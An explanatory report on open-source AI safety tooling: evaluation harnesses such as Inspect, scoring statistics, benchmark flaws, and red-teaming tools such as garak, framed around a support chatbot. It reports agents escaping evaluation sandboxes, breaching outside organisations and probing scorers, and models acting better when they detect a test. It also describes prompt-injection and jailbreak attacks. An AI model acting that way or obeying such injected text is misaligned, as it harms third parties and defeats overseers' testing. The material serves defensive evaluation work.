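# Open-source tools for AI safety: evaluation, red-teaming, interpretability, monitoring and governance

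## What counts as an open-source AI safety tool, and what kinds there are

Open-source AI safety tools are programs, test sets and document templates that help people find out whether an AI system behaves acceptably, or stop it when it does not. Anyone may download, use, change and share them. Developers use them before a release, researchers on published models, and some journalists and public bodies on products they did not build.

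Neither "open-source" nor "safety" has a precise definition. Some researchers use "safety" to mean preventing accidents, and others use it to mean steering a system towards chosen values, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. François and colleagues prefer a broad definition, the absence of harm to people or the environment from what a system does, but add that nobody can vouch for a system's safety without knowing what it is for. A school might tolerate a rate of wrong answers in a homework helper that would be intolerable in a hospital. The tools are therefore easier to sort with a particular product in mind.

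### Five questions about one chatbot

Suppose a broadband company is about to release a customer support chatbot. The chatbot runs on a language model with open weights (model parameters that anyone can download). The company has connected it to the customer database and lets it issue refunds of up to £50.

The team will first want to know what the system can do. It writes 400 questions from old support calls, each with a correct answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items like this, with a rule for scoring the answers. A harness is the software that runs the items on the target (the model or application under test), records what happens and computes the scores; some harnesses come without any test items. The scorer is the part that decides whether a response passes or fails. It may use string matching, a classifier, a human reviewer or a second language model, called a judge model.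 If the chatbot gets 368 questions right, the team can report 92%. That figure holds for questions like those 400, but may hold much less well for a customer who writes in Polish. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract, reports that benchmarks in six languages exposed significant fragility in language models across languages, and criticises evaluation tools for often working in only one language.

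A high score on polite questions is also weak evidence about hostile ones. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the target fail. One message claims to come from a manager and orders a refund of £500. Another arrives with an invoice attached, and the invoice contains a line instructing the chatbot to print the previous customer's address. A red-teaming tool can send thousands of such attempts. It returns an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the scorer counts as having made the target fail, and a transcript of each attempt, the full record of the conversation including any calls the chatbot made to other software. A rate of zero means that these particular attempts failed, provided the scorer judged them correctly. (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has reviewed red-teaming tools separately.)

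The company then finds that its chatbot refuses to help customers who ask how to kill a frozen process on a router. The transcripts don't show why. Interpretability tools work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. An engineer can use these tools to look for an internal pattern that goes with refusing, alter it, and see whether the answer changes. Most of them need open weights. If the company had rented a closed model through an API (a connection through which one program sends requests to another), its engineer could not have examined the activations at all, and some much simpler measurements would have been impossible too. For example, François and colleagues note that when a service returns no probability scores, developers cannot compute average precision, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones.

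After launch, the company needs to know what the system is doing. Monitoring software stores a trace for each request, which is a structured record of the steps the application took to answer it, such as searching a database, retrieving a help page and issuing a refund. A guardrail checks inputs or outputs as they pass and can block or change them, for instance by stopping any reply that contains another customer's address. François and colleagues observe that most closed models that companies reach through an API come with some of these filters built in, so a company that runs an open model has to do more of this work itself. Monitoring has the advantage of covering real customers rather than invented ones, but it still mainly catches harms that somebody thought to define.

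Governance tools help answer business clients and regulators who ask who has checked an AI system. They are mostly documents, such as a model card (a standard form that describes a model, its intended uses and its test results), a list of risks with a person responsible for each, or a checklist to sign before release. A completed form does not prove that its answers are true. The evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, usually from the other four kinds of tool.

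| Kind of tool | Access it needs | When people use it | What it outputs | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Chat interface or API; for some measures, probability scores | When choosing a model, and again after each change | Benchmark scores, transcripts | Developers, research groups, public institutes |
| Red-teaming | Chat interface for the model alone; a test copy of the whole application for attacks through documents or connected software | Before release and after each fix | Attack success rates, transcripts of the attacks | Security staff, outside testers |
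| Interpretability | Model weights | During research, or when a behaviour needs explaining | Activations, and candidate explanations that still need testing | Researchers, specialist engineers |
| Monitoring and guardrails | The running application | From launch onwards | Traces, alerts, blocked or altered messages | The team that operates the product |
| Governance and documentation | Paperwork: test results, design records, the people responsible | Throughout, with a deadline at sign-off | Model cards, completed checklists, reports | Compliance staff, auditors |

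The categories overlap in practice. A classifier that blocks abusive replies in production can also score responses in a red-teaming run, and many evaluation harnesses can send attacks as easily as benchmark questions.

### What people actually download

Most of these projects are kept in a repository, a folder of files with the complete history of changes to them, usually on a public site such as GitHub. Each recorded change is called a commit. The maintainers (the people or organizations with the right to accept changes and publish versions) periodically mark one state of the files as a release and give it a number. They often also publish it as a package, a bundle that a standard installer can fetch with one command. To repeat the broadband company's test, an outsider needs the release number or commit identifier of the red-teaming tool as well as its name, because the attacks or the scorer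 may have changed between releases.

The word "tool" covers things that require very different work from their users. A library is code that programmers call from their own programs. A command-line tool is a finished program that users run by typing a command, usually with a settings file. A dataset of attack prompts needs a harness to send the prompts to the system being tested. A classifier model needs hardware to run on and has its own error rate, which the company should measure on its customers' messages. A written checklist needs someone who knows the answers and has the authority to delay a release if one of them is bad.

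Public catalogues mix all of these. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes toolkits and software, but also technical documentation, certification and standards. In June 2026 the OECD added GovLLM, an open-source program that uses a panel of small judge models to evaluate each response of a running system against governance profiles. That month it also added an entry describing the result of Amazon's evaluation of its Nova Premier model under its own safety framework. The entry doesn't provide software that others can install and run on a chatbot.

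Inclusion in the catalogue is weak evidence of quality. When the OECD retrieves code repositories, it selects them by popularity, keeping those in the top tenth by forks (copies that other users make to change the code) and stars (bookmarks). The OECD also states in a disclaimer, for example under the entry for the *Mozilla Open Source Audit Tooling (OAT) Project*, that it has neither vetted nor endorsed what it lists.

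### Which licences count as open source

Putting code on a public website does not make it open source, because without a licence, copyright law generally lets only the author copy or modify it.

The simplest licences are permissive. The MIT licence lets a company use, change and sell the code as long as it keeps the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache-2.0 allows the same and expressly grants users the contributors' patent rights, but anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent loses those rights. It also requires anyone who distributes changed files to mark them as changed. These differences rarely matter to a company that only wants to test a chatbot.

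Copyleft licences also require anyone who distributes a program built on the licensed code to offer its source code on the same terms. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL). Use inside a company does not trigger this duty, so the broadband company could run a GPL attack tool on its own machines without publishing any code. If it put a GPL filter inside an app that customers install, it would probably have to publish the source code of the combined program. A variant, the Affero GPL, extends the duty to online services. A company that modifies the program and lets people use it over a network must offer those people its modified source code.

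Under the open-core model, a firm sells extra features or services alongside a free, openly licensed program. The free program is open source, but a feature a team has read about, such as shared storage of results or a permissions system, may be available only to paying customers.

Source-available licences are easy to mistake for open-source ones because they let anyone read the code, but they forbid certain uses, most often commercial use. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, requires that an open-source licence restrict no field of endeavour, including business, so a non-commercial licence does not qualify even if the files are public on GitHub. This issue comes up often with test sets and models. A single project may offer its code under the MIT licence, its questions under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence and its classifier under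 the model developer's own terms. The broadband company could then use the code freely but would need permission to use the questions.

The term "open source" is even less clear when applied to models. François and colleagues write "open" instead, to include models whose weights are public but whose other parts, such as the training data, are not. They also distinguish the openness of a tool from that of the model it is used with. PAPILLON, for instance, is an open tool for use with closed models. It uses a local open model to rewrite a user's query to keep private data from reaching the closed one.

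Openness is particularly valuable in a safety tool because outsiders can read the scorer and see what counts as a failure. It also makes attack software available to anyone. François and colleagues respond to that objection by quoting the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which says security specialists generally agree that publishing such tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers, many of whom would obtain them anyway. This judgement comes from decades of conventional security work. CISA presents it as a lesson from history and cautions that nobody can foresee every use of AI. Open-source licences also do not oblige anyone to maintain a project.

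### How earlier surveys divided the field

Earlier authors divided the field differently from the five kinds used here. Dotan (2021), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, summarises a typology by Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman that separates impact assessments, technical and design tools, and auditing tools.

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) covers far more tools, 390 in its first version and 435 in a later one. It deals with AI audits, which it defines as independent evaluations of deployed systems, and counts as a tool any software, service, framework or other artefact that people use to carry one out. The researchers also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from technology companies, public agencies, universities, newsrooms and campaign groups. They sorted the tools by the audit stage at which people would use them. The counts in the table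 come from the first version, and the last column shows where each stage falls among the five kinds.

| Stage of the audit | Tools | An example | Nearest of the five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 | AI Incident Database | None |
| Finding and managing standards | 184 | Model Cards | Governance |
| Transparency infrastructure (access that the operator provides) | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen | None |
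| Collecting data from outside | 42 | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets | None |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Fairlearn | Evaluation, red-teaming, interpretability, monitoring |
| Communicating results | 2 | Google's Facets | None |
| Advocacy | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub | None |

The counts add up to 412, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. A summary table in the same paper gives slightly higher figures for most stages, but the pattern is the same. Standards and performance analysis account for 300 of the 412, while discovering harms, communicating results and advocacy together account for 58. The broadband company would find plenty of tools for measuring its chatbot and doing its paperwork, but very few would help a customer whom the chatbot wrongly denied a refund, or a consumer group trying to show that this happens to many people.

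That imbalance is the main finding of Ojewale and colleagues, who argue that evaluation alone does not hold anyone accountable for a system's behaviour. The same criticism can fairly be made of the five kinds of tool in the table, which reflect the questions a company has before releasing a product and omit most of an outside investigator's work. Evaluation can even make a bad idea seem respectable. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of software that claims to predict "criminality" from data about a person. A tool can report that software's accuracy precisely without anyone asking whether the software should exist.

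Practitioners also had doubts about the stages that had plenty of tools. "I'm still not convinced of the validity, even, of some of those methods," an auditor at a start-up told the researchers about tools for monitoring and validation. Others found standards too vague to apply or complained that tools were no longer maintained. Many adapted existing tools or wrote their own.

Ojewale and colleagues report that 77.9% of the 390 tools in the survey were freely available and open source, but the survey counts documents as well as software. Only 98 of the tools had a GitHub repository, and only 8% of the standards tools, the largest group, included any code or data. That group contains 75 statements of principle and similar documents, along with 41 checklists and other self-assessments. Proprietary tools made up 30.1% of those for performance analysis, where outsiders most need to inspect the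 method, and 42.4% of those for explaining a model's behaviour.

The survey team acknowledges that it searched in English, found mostly Western tools, and recruited interviewees through its own networks, with 22 of the 27 interviews in North America. The search dates matter more for this report, because 329 of the 390 tools (84%) were on the list before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The team had 148 tools after its first search in August 2022, added 181 by October 2022, and added another 61 by September 2023.

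Most of the list therefore comes from a period when an audit typically meant checking a system that ranked, sorted or predicted, such as a hiring filter, a risk score or a social media feed. Tests for unequal treatment of groups and measures of how much each input contributes to a prediction suit such systems well. They are of little use against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as an invoice. Ojewale and colleagues filed adversarial testing and monitoring as two subcategories of accuracy evaluation, which was reasonable at the time. By 2025 François and colleagues were naming weak defences against prompt injection in agentic systems, which act through other software, as one of the field's significant gaps. *Traccia* (2026), which presents a governance platform, puts monitoring tools in their own class, separate from platforms for evaluating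 a model's behaviour and software for tracking training experiments. It traces the monitoring tools to software that engineers already used to watch cloud services.

The later version of the survey adds 45 tools but still mainly covers the earlier field. Its finding about neglected stages may well hold for newer tools, but its counts can't be used to confirm that, and they are a poor guide to how many red-teaming tools, guardrails or interpretability libraries are available in 2026.

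## Running an evaluation: harnesses and benchmark collections

The broadband company could put its 400 support questions to the chatbot with a short script, but a harness also retries failed requests and makes it easy to repeat the test next month with another model. More than two dozen harnesses exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, and they do not always give the same model the same score on the same questions.

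Inspect is a good harness to follow step by step because it keeps the parts of an evaluation separate. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released it in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs.

### One evaluation in Inspect

An Inspect evaluation is a short Python file that defines a task with a dataset, a solver and a scorer. UK AISI's *Tutorial* includes a small example that tests whether a model gives sound security advice.

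The dataset is a table of samples, each pairing an input for the model with a reference answer, which Inspect's files label "target". For example, one input asks which attributes to set on website cookies for strong security, and its reference answer is "secure samesite and httponly".

The solver is the series of steps by which the model produces its answer, so changing it changes the test even if the questions stay the same. The solver here has two steps. The first adds a standing instruction that casts the model as a security expert and asks for a reply of a few words, and the second calls the model once. Solvers can be much longer. Another example in the tutorial gives the model a hint if it asks for one.

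The scorer then compares the answer with the reference. Simple text matching would fail a model that listed the right cookie attributes in a different order, so this example uses a judge model. By default, the judge is the model under test. UK AISI lets users name a different grader when they start the run, and anyone comparing two models should do so, since otherwise each candidate marks its own paper. (Judge models also make mistakes, which are a bigger problem in red-teaming.)

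One command starts the run, and Inspect writes a log with the settings and each sample's input, answer and score. Users can read the log in a browser or turn it into a table with one row per sample. They should read at least some of it, because the summary score doesn't show why a response was marked incorrect. In a mathematics example from the same tutorial, the scorer looks for a line beginning "ANSWER:" and marks the response incorrect if it finds none. A model that solves the problem but formats its reply differently therefore gets the same zero as a model that can't solve it. The log records "No answer" beside a sample where the line is missing.

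The broadband company could load its 400 questions from a spreadsheet, send each one to a test copy of the chatbot, and have a separate judge model compare the replies with the correct answers.

### Letting the model act

The chatbot also issues refunds, and a list of questions and answers can't test that properly. To test refunds, the company needs an agent task, in which the model works through many steps and uses software.

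The tutorial's example is a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard format in computer security. The model gets access to a Linux machine and has to find a hidden string, the flag. The solver is now a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and sees the result, repeating until it submits an answer. The model has one tool for shell commands and another for Python code. It may submit up to three answers, and Inspect stops it after 30 messages. The scorer passes the sample if the submitted answer contains the flag.

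This scorer needs no judge model, but it checks only the final string. An agent that finds the flag in a file left behind by mistake scores the same as one that breaks in as intended. The limits also affect the score. An agent will usually do better with three attempts than with one, so a published result should state how many were allowed.

The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. In this example, the sandbox is a Docker container, a walled-off set of processes on an ordinary computer. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect itself stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so the agent's code does not run alongside the program that scores it. The Institute acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might in future try to attack Inspect's own code through what it sends back.

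The toolkit has plugins for Docker, for Kubernetes (which manages many containers at once) and for Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines and gives the strongest isolation of the three. UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes to guide the choice: which tools the model may use, how hard it would be to escape to the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. The broadband company's test needs little protection for the host, since its chatbot can't run code. But it must have a fake refund service, so that no test pays out real money and the scorer can check the fake ledger for refunds above £50 instead of relying on what the chatbot claims it did.

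### Ready-made evaluations and the Engineering Playbook

Few teams write all their tests themselves. Inspect Evals is a collection of evaluations that volunteers and staff have converted to run in Inspect. UK AISI built it with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute. It began with dozens of evaluations, according to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*, had more than 70 by mid-2025, and now has over 200. The collection includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; Cybench, which measures offensive hacking skill; and AgentHarm, which tests whether a model's safeguards hold when someone asks it to carry out harmful tasks.

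*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how a benchmark gets into the collection. Volunteers work in five-week cohorts and begin by writing a plan, which a project manager reviews. They write automated tests for any custom tools and scorers, then run a leading model and check that its score falls within 5% of the published one. Deviations are fairly common because benchmark authors often leave out details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Contributors run the whole dataset when they can, but often use a random subset that costs at most $100 or covers 10–20% of the items.

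This process should catch large errors in a conversion but is much less likely to catch small ones. Abbas and colleagues themselves warn that a widely used collection can spread its mistakes across the whole research community.

The benchmarks in the collection also differ in size and setup in ways their names don't show. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue that covers Inspect Evals and related packages, lists 5,000 samples for the programming test APPS, 164 for HumanEval and 2 for RExBench. It has two entries for SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 tasks in which an agent works on real software projects. One isolates each project's version history from the agent and blocks access to GitHub, presumably so the agent can't look up the fix. Two SWE-bench Pro scores from Inspect may therefore come from rather different tests.

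A harness is also only part of what a large testing programme needs. On 18 June 2026 UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure behind its own evaluations, with links to open-source code where it exists. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides that infrastructure into five layers:

- **Evaluate** is the testing framework, that is, Inspect and the evaluations written for it.
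- **Isolate** covers sandboxes, with containment that matches the risk of the work.
- **Connect** sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that an organisation can audit the calls and control their cost.
- **Run** is the platform a researcher works from, including the machine, the data and the computing power.
- **Scale** provides supercomputer-scale hosting for the largest open-weight models.

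Teams can adopt the layers separately. The broadband company needs the first layer and some of the second, and it could use a spending cap on its account for the third layer's cost control. A new public institute that plans to test dozens of models would probably need all five, and would otherwise have to work out most of them from scratch.

### How the other harnesses differ

Inspect's main rivals have different origins. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, wrote lm-evaluation-harness to run academic benchmarks on language models. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models built HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) to run the same tests on many models. LightEval comes from Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models and datasets. DeepEval, from the company Confident AI, structures an evaluation much like a software test, with a threshold that each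 case has to meet. OpenAI Evals combines a framework with a public registry of tests.

| Harness | How users define a test | How it usually scores | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Python task with dataset, solver and scorer | Text match, judge model or custom code | Agents; also question sets |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Settings file for each benchmark | Token probabilities or generated text | Academic benchmarks on open-weight models |
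| HELM | Scenarios with shared prompts and several metrics | Mostly generated text | Comparing many models on academic benchmarks |
| LightEval | Python task that can run on several local or remote systems | Token probabilities or generated text | Academic benchmarks during model development |
| DeepEval | Test cases with pass thresholds | Mostly judge models | Applications such as support chatbots |
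| OpenAI Evals | Data file plus a short registry entry | Text match or judge model | Simple custom question sets |

The broadband company's choice depends on what it is testing. If it is still deciding between two open-weight models, lm-evaluation-harness or LightEval will compare them on public benchmarks. Once it has built the chatbot, those scores are a poor measure of the whole product, which also includes a customer database and a refund tool. DeepEval would fit into the checks its programmers already run after each code change. Inspect is better for testing the refund task.

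Moving results from one harness to another is awkward. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes the result formats of lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect as mutually incompatible, and offers a common format with converters for all three. The shared format makes it easier to see that two runs used different settings, but it can't make the scores from those runs comparable.

### Two ways to mark a multiple-choice question

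The table's distinction between token probabilities and generated text matters because it can change which model scores higher. A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one.

One way to mark a multiple-choice question with options A to D is to let the model write a reply and check whether it is the right letter. Another is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. The model scores a point if the correct letter has the highest probability, even if its most likely next word was something else. The second method helps weaker models, whose probabilities often contain some information about the answer even when their replies are not in the required form.

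A third method compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. The harness adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … 

where each probability takes account of the question and the tokens before it. Longer answers tend to lose, because each extra token makes the total smaller. An answer of four tokens at probability 0.5 each has a total probability of about 0.063, while one of eight tokens at 0.6 each has only 0.017. If the harness divides the sum of logarithms by the number of tokens, the eight-token answer wins instead. Both rules are defensible, and they pick different answers.

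Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* measured in 2023 how different implementations of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, affect scores. The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, HELM checked the letter the model generated, and lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Their prompts also differed slightly.

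| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

LLaMA-65B scored about 8 points higher than Falcon-40B under the original code but about 4 points lower under lm-evaluation-harness. Contributors later changed the harness to match the original method, so harness scores from before and after that change aren't comparable either. Probability scoring also doesn't work for closed models that return no probabilities.

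### How far a score can move by chance

Even a single harness with fixed settings gives a score with some luck in it. Suppose the company cuts its set to 200 questions to save money and the chatbot gets 150 right, or 75%. If those 200 are a random sample of what customers ask, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.75 × 0.25/200) ≈ 0.031

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. That is 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 6 points, so it runs from 69% to 81%. The company's earlier result of 368 right out of 400 has a narrower interval, about 2.7 points either way.

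Now a second model gets 158 of the same 200 questions right, or 79%. It looks 4 points better. The simplest comparison treats the two scores as independent and combines their standard errors:

√(3.06² + 2.88²) ≈ 4.2 points

The 95% interval for the difference is 4 ± 8.2 points, or about −4 to +12, so on this evidence the second model might well be the worse one. With scores like these, the company would need roughly 850 questions per model before a 4-point gap exceeded the margin of error.

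The company can often get a more precise comparison without adding questions. Both models answered the same 200, so it can compare them question by question, a paired analysis that Abbas and colleagues recommend. Each question gets +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is the standard deviation of these scores divided by √n.

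The result depends on how often the models disagree. If the second model alone was right on 10 questions and the first alone on 2, the interval is 4 ± 3.4 points, and the second model is probably better. If the split was 29 to 21, the gap is still 8 questions, but the interval is 4 ± 6.9 and the difference could easily be luck. Two leaderboard scores can't distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to publish each model's answer to every question.

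Models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Repeating each question reduces the standard error, but only up to a point. Suppose 0.06 of the 0.1875 variance per question in the 75% score comes from the model's inconsistency, and the rest from some questions being harder than others. Asking every question four times and averaging the results would cut the standard error from 3.1 to 2.7 points. Asking a thousand times would only cut it to 2.5, because there are still just 200 questions. To choose the number of repeats, Abbas and colleagues run 100 random questions ten times each and compare the two kinds of variance.

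Their own 5% check can be hard to apply. By the same arithmetic, a correct conversion tested on a random subset of 100 questions would miss a published score of 75% by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time.

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of harnesses in use, found that only 22.8% support uncertainty quantification. Small gaps between leading models may therefore not be real, and some don't matter much even when they are. Lambert, in *Lecture 12*, recalls that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with tiny differences on the headline benchmarks that did not show which one to use.

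### Why the same test gives different scores

Sampling error is at least easy to calculate. Errors in the set-up can be much bigger, and no interval includes them.

Prompt wording matters less than it used to, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four libraries' code for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each library used a different prompt, and the default temperatures were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread was not statistically significant with so few questions, and scores from repeated runs of one implementation varied about as much.

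For agents, larger differences now come from the scaffold, the software that gives the model its prompts and tools and runs it in a loop. (Some researchers confusingly call this the harness too.) Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repair tasks, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a similar example from SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. Using a common scaffold makes comparisons between models fairer, but a stronger scaffold is more relevant for estimating how much damage an agent could do at its best.

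An open-weight model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Some hosts that Epoch tested returned empty or cut-off replies. One never received the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

The most systematic measurements of how scoring methods affect results come from cybersecurity. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through eight benchmarks, varying one step of the scoring process at a time where they could. Switching between probability scoring and generated text affected eight of the ten models. The median gap was 2.8 points and the largest was 40.9. Changing the rule that extracts the answer from the reply also affected eight models, with a median gap of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7.

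Most of these choices lower a model's score by a point or two, but occasionally one makes the result meaningless. In one benchmark, the software stopped the model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 starts with reasoning, and the line break came before any answer, so the benchmark scored blank replies, which anyone reading a few transcripts would have noticed. Fixing this and related settings for long reasoning raised Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 points.

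Smaller faults are harder to spot, and they affect rankings. When Berriche and colleagues applied one standard set of choices to every benchmark, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. They do not claim that their standard is the correct one. It uses a judge model to extract and mark answers, and others could reasonably choose a different method.

Ordinary programming errors also corrupt results. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* describes one in the lm-evaluation-harness version of BBQ, a test for social bias in which "unknown" is often the right answer. The code relied on the "unknown" answers being in certain positions, and it silently misclassified more than 8,000 answers on a dataset that arranged them differently. *Position* (2026) reports a worse fault in its authors' own harness, where a mismatch between two programming languages caused the harness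 to record every failed script as a success.

Both errors produced normal-looking scores. An easy precaution is to test the scorer on a dozen answers known to be right and a dozen known to be wrong before the first real run. The broadband company should include some answers in Polish.

Readers of published scores can rarely make such checks because the settings are missing. In the database behind *Every Eval Ever*, model providers disclosed generation settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time, according to IBM Research. Scores are fairly repeatable, though, when people publish how they got them. When the project's researchers re-ran tests from HELM's leaderboards, the results mostly matched the official records, and the researchers traced the mismatches to faults in procedure.

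### Faulty questions and leaked answers

A harness can work correctly and still run a bad test. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, which had been the standard coding benchmark for agents. The Decoder described the results in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them and they looked suspicious. At least 59.4% of the 138, about 82 problems or a sixth of the benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate may be much lower among the problems that models usually solve.

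Disagreement between models helps find faulty benchmark questions, but it doesn't prove that a question is faulty. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions where most models disagreed with the official answer, then had an automated system check 998 of them against web sources. The system confirmed 238 as benchmark errors and found that in 653 cases the official answer was right and the models were wrong.

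OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems. A model that has memorized an answer gets credit for skill it may not have. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable because anyone's training data can include them, and an agent with web access may find the answers during the test. Private test sets avoid much of this, but outsiders can't inspect them, and Abbas and colleagues note that there is no standard way for a project like theirs to get access. The broadband company has an advantage because its questions come from its own call records and should stay off the internet.

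Some models also recognise that they are in a test without having seen the questions. A fictional company with three customers and a convenient password file, for example, is a strong hint. If the model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, a good safety score is weak evidence of how it will behave after launch. Inspect's companion package, Inspect Scout, uses a judge model to answer a question about each finished transcript. UK AISI suggests using it to flag this kind of awareness, as well as refusals and badly configured environments. Scout can only find what appears in the transcript, so it will miss a model that recognises the test but doesn't mention it.

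### When the sandbox fails

Weak isolation used to be a risk mainly because an agent might reach the answer key and invalidate its score. It became a threat to outside computers too in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents had been exchanging messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

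Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

An open-source sandbox would not necessarily have prevented either incident. Docker and Proxmox enforce the rules they are given, and they will run a container that has an unnecessary route to the internet. Of the three axes in UK AISI's scheme, a small team is most likely to get the network wrong, because agents often need some access to install software or call a model. It is safer to block everything, allow the few addresses the test requires, and then confirm from inside the sandbox that a forbidden address can't be reached before running the agent. For the broadband company, the forbidden addresses include its live customer database and the real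 refund service.

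## Red-teaming a model or application

Before red-teaming its chatbot, the broadband company has to decide which attacker it is worried about. Security teams record this in a threat model, which describes who might attack, what access they would have, why they would do it, and what harm would follow.

Red-teaming the chatbot requires at least three scenarios. In the first, a customer wants a refund of more than £50 and can only type into the chat window. In the second, a fraudster never talks to the chatbot but sends the company an invoice with hidden instructions to get another customer's address. The third has no attacker. A customer asks how to leave a contract early, follows the chatbot's wrong answer and has to pay a penalty.

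CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out in a review of red-teaming tools that each tool has a threat model built in. It uses the analogy of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. Lockpicks help them test the doors, but would look suspicious on someone trying to talk a clerk into opening the vault. A software tool's threat model depends on details such as which formats it can send, which attacks it includes and how much it automates. For example, a tool that only sends chat messages can't test the invoice attack.

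The mismatch can be less obvious, as in CSET's example of an office assistant that reads and writes email. A tool that hides instructions in emails can show whether an outsider could make the assistant leak company data, but it reveals little about whether the assistant might damage the company's systems on its own while working for an honest user.

### Ready-made attacks or a kit for building them

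In a review that came after GPT-5's release in August 2025, CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources. Eighteen could run tests directly against a target, while the other five could only assist testers, for example by generating prompts. The list grew out of conversations with people in the field, so the counts may not be representative of all available resources.

The 18 tools range between two designs. Benchmark-style tools come with a set of attacks and a largely fixed threat model. They are convenient to run, but their attacks become outdated unless a developer keeps adding new ones, and CSET notes that many of these tools have no active developer. Harness-style tools provide the software for running tests but leave the team to supply the tests, which takes programming skill. CSET gives garak as a typical benchmark-style tool and Inspect as a typical harness-style tool.

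Over half of the tools used a generative model as a scorer. CSET found none with explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and no discussion in the documentation of how reliable the model-based scores were. A user of these tools therefore often had no way to know what an attack success rate was worth. (Two of the main projects have since published figures.)

A full log of a long run can be too much to read, as CSET notes, but the broadband company should insist on one so it can check a sample.

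### garak: known attacks, one after another

garak is a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, explain that they modelled it on Nmap, a program that finds out which services a computer offers by sending it messages and analysing the replies. garak does much the same with prompts.

Its connection to the target is called a generator. A generator can connect to a model on the user's own machine, a hosted model or any program that takes text and returns text, so the company can test the whole chatbot instead of only the model inside it.

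The attacks come from probes. Each probe tries to elicit one kind of failure and may send thousands of prompts. Some try jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. One probe asks for malware, and another checks whether the target recommends software packages that don't exist, because an attacker could register the invented name and publish malicious code under it. Optional components called buffs alter the prompts before they are sent, for example by paraphrasing them or encoding them in another alphabet.

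Detectors then score the replies. Some search for fixed words, and others are small classifiers trained to recognise features such as toxic text. The detector for invented packages looks the name up in a public registry. Garak's harness connects the probes and detectors. By default, it takes one probe at a time and runs the detectors that belong to that probe on the output, according to NVIDIA's *How garak runs*.

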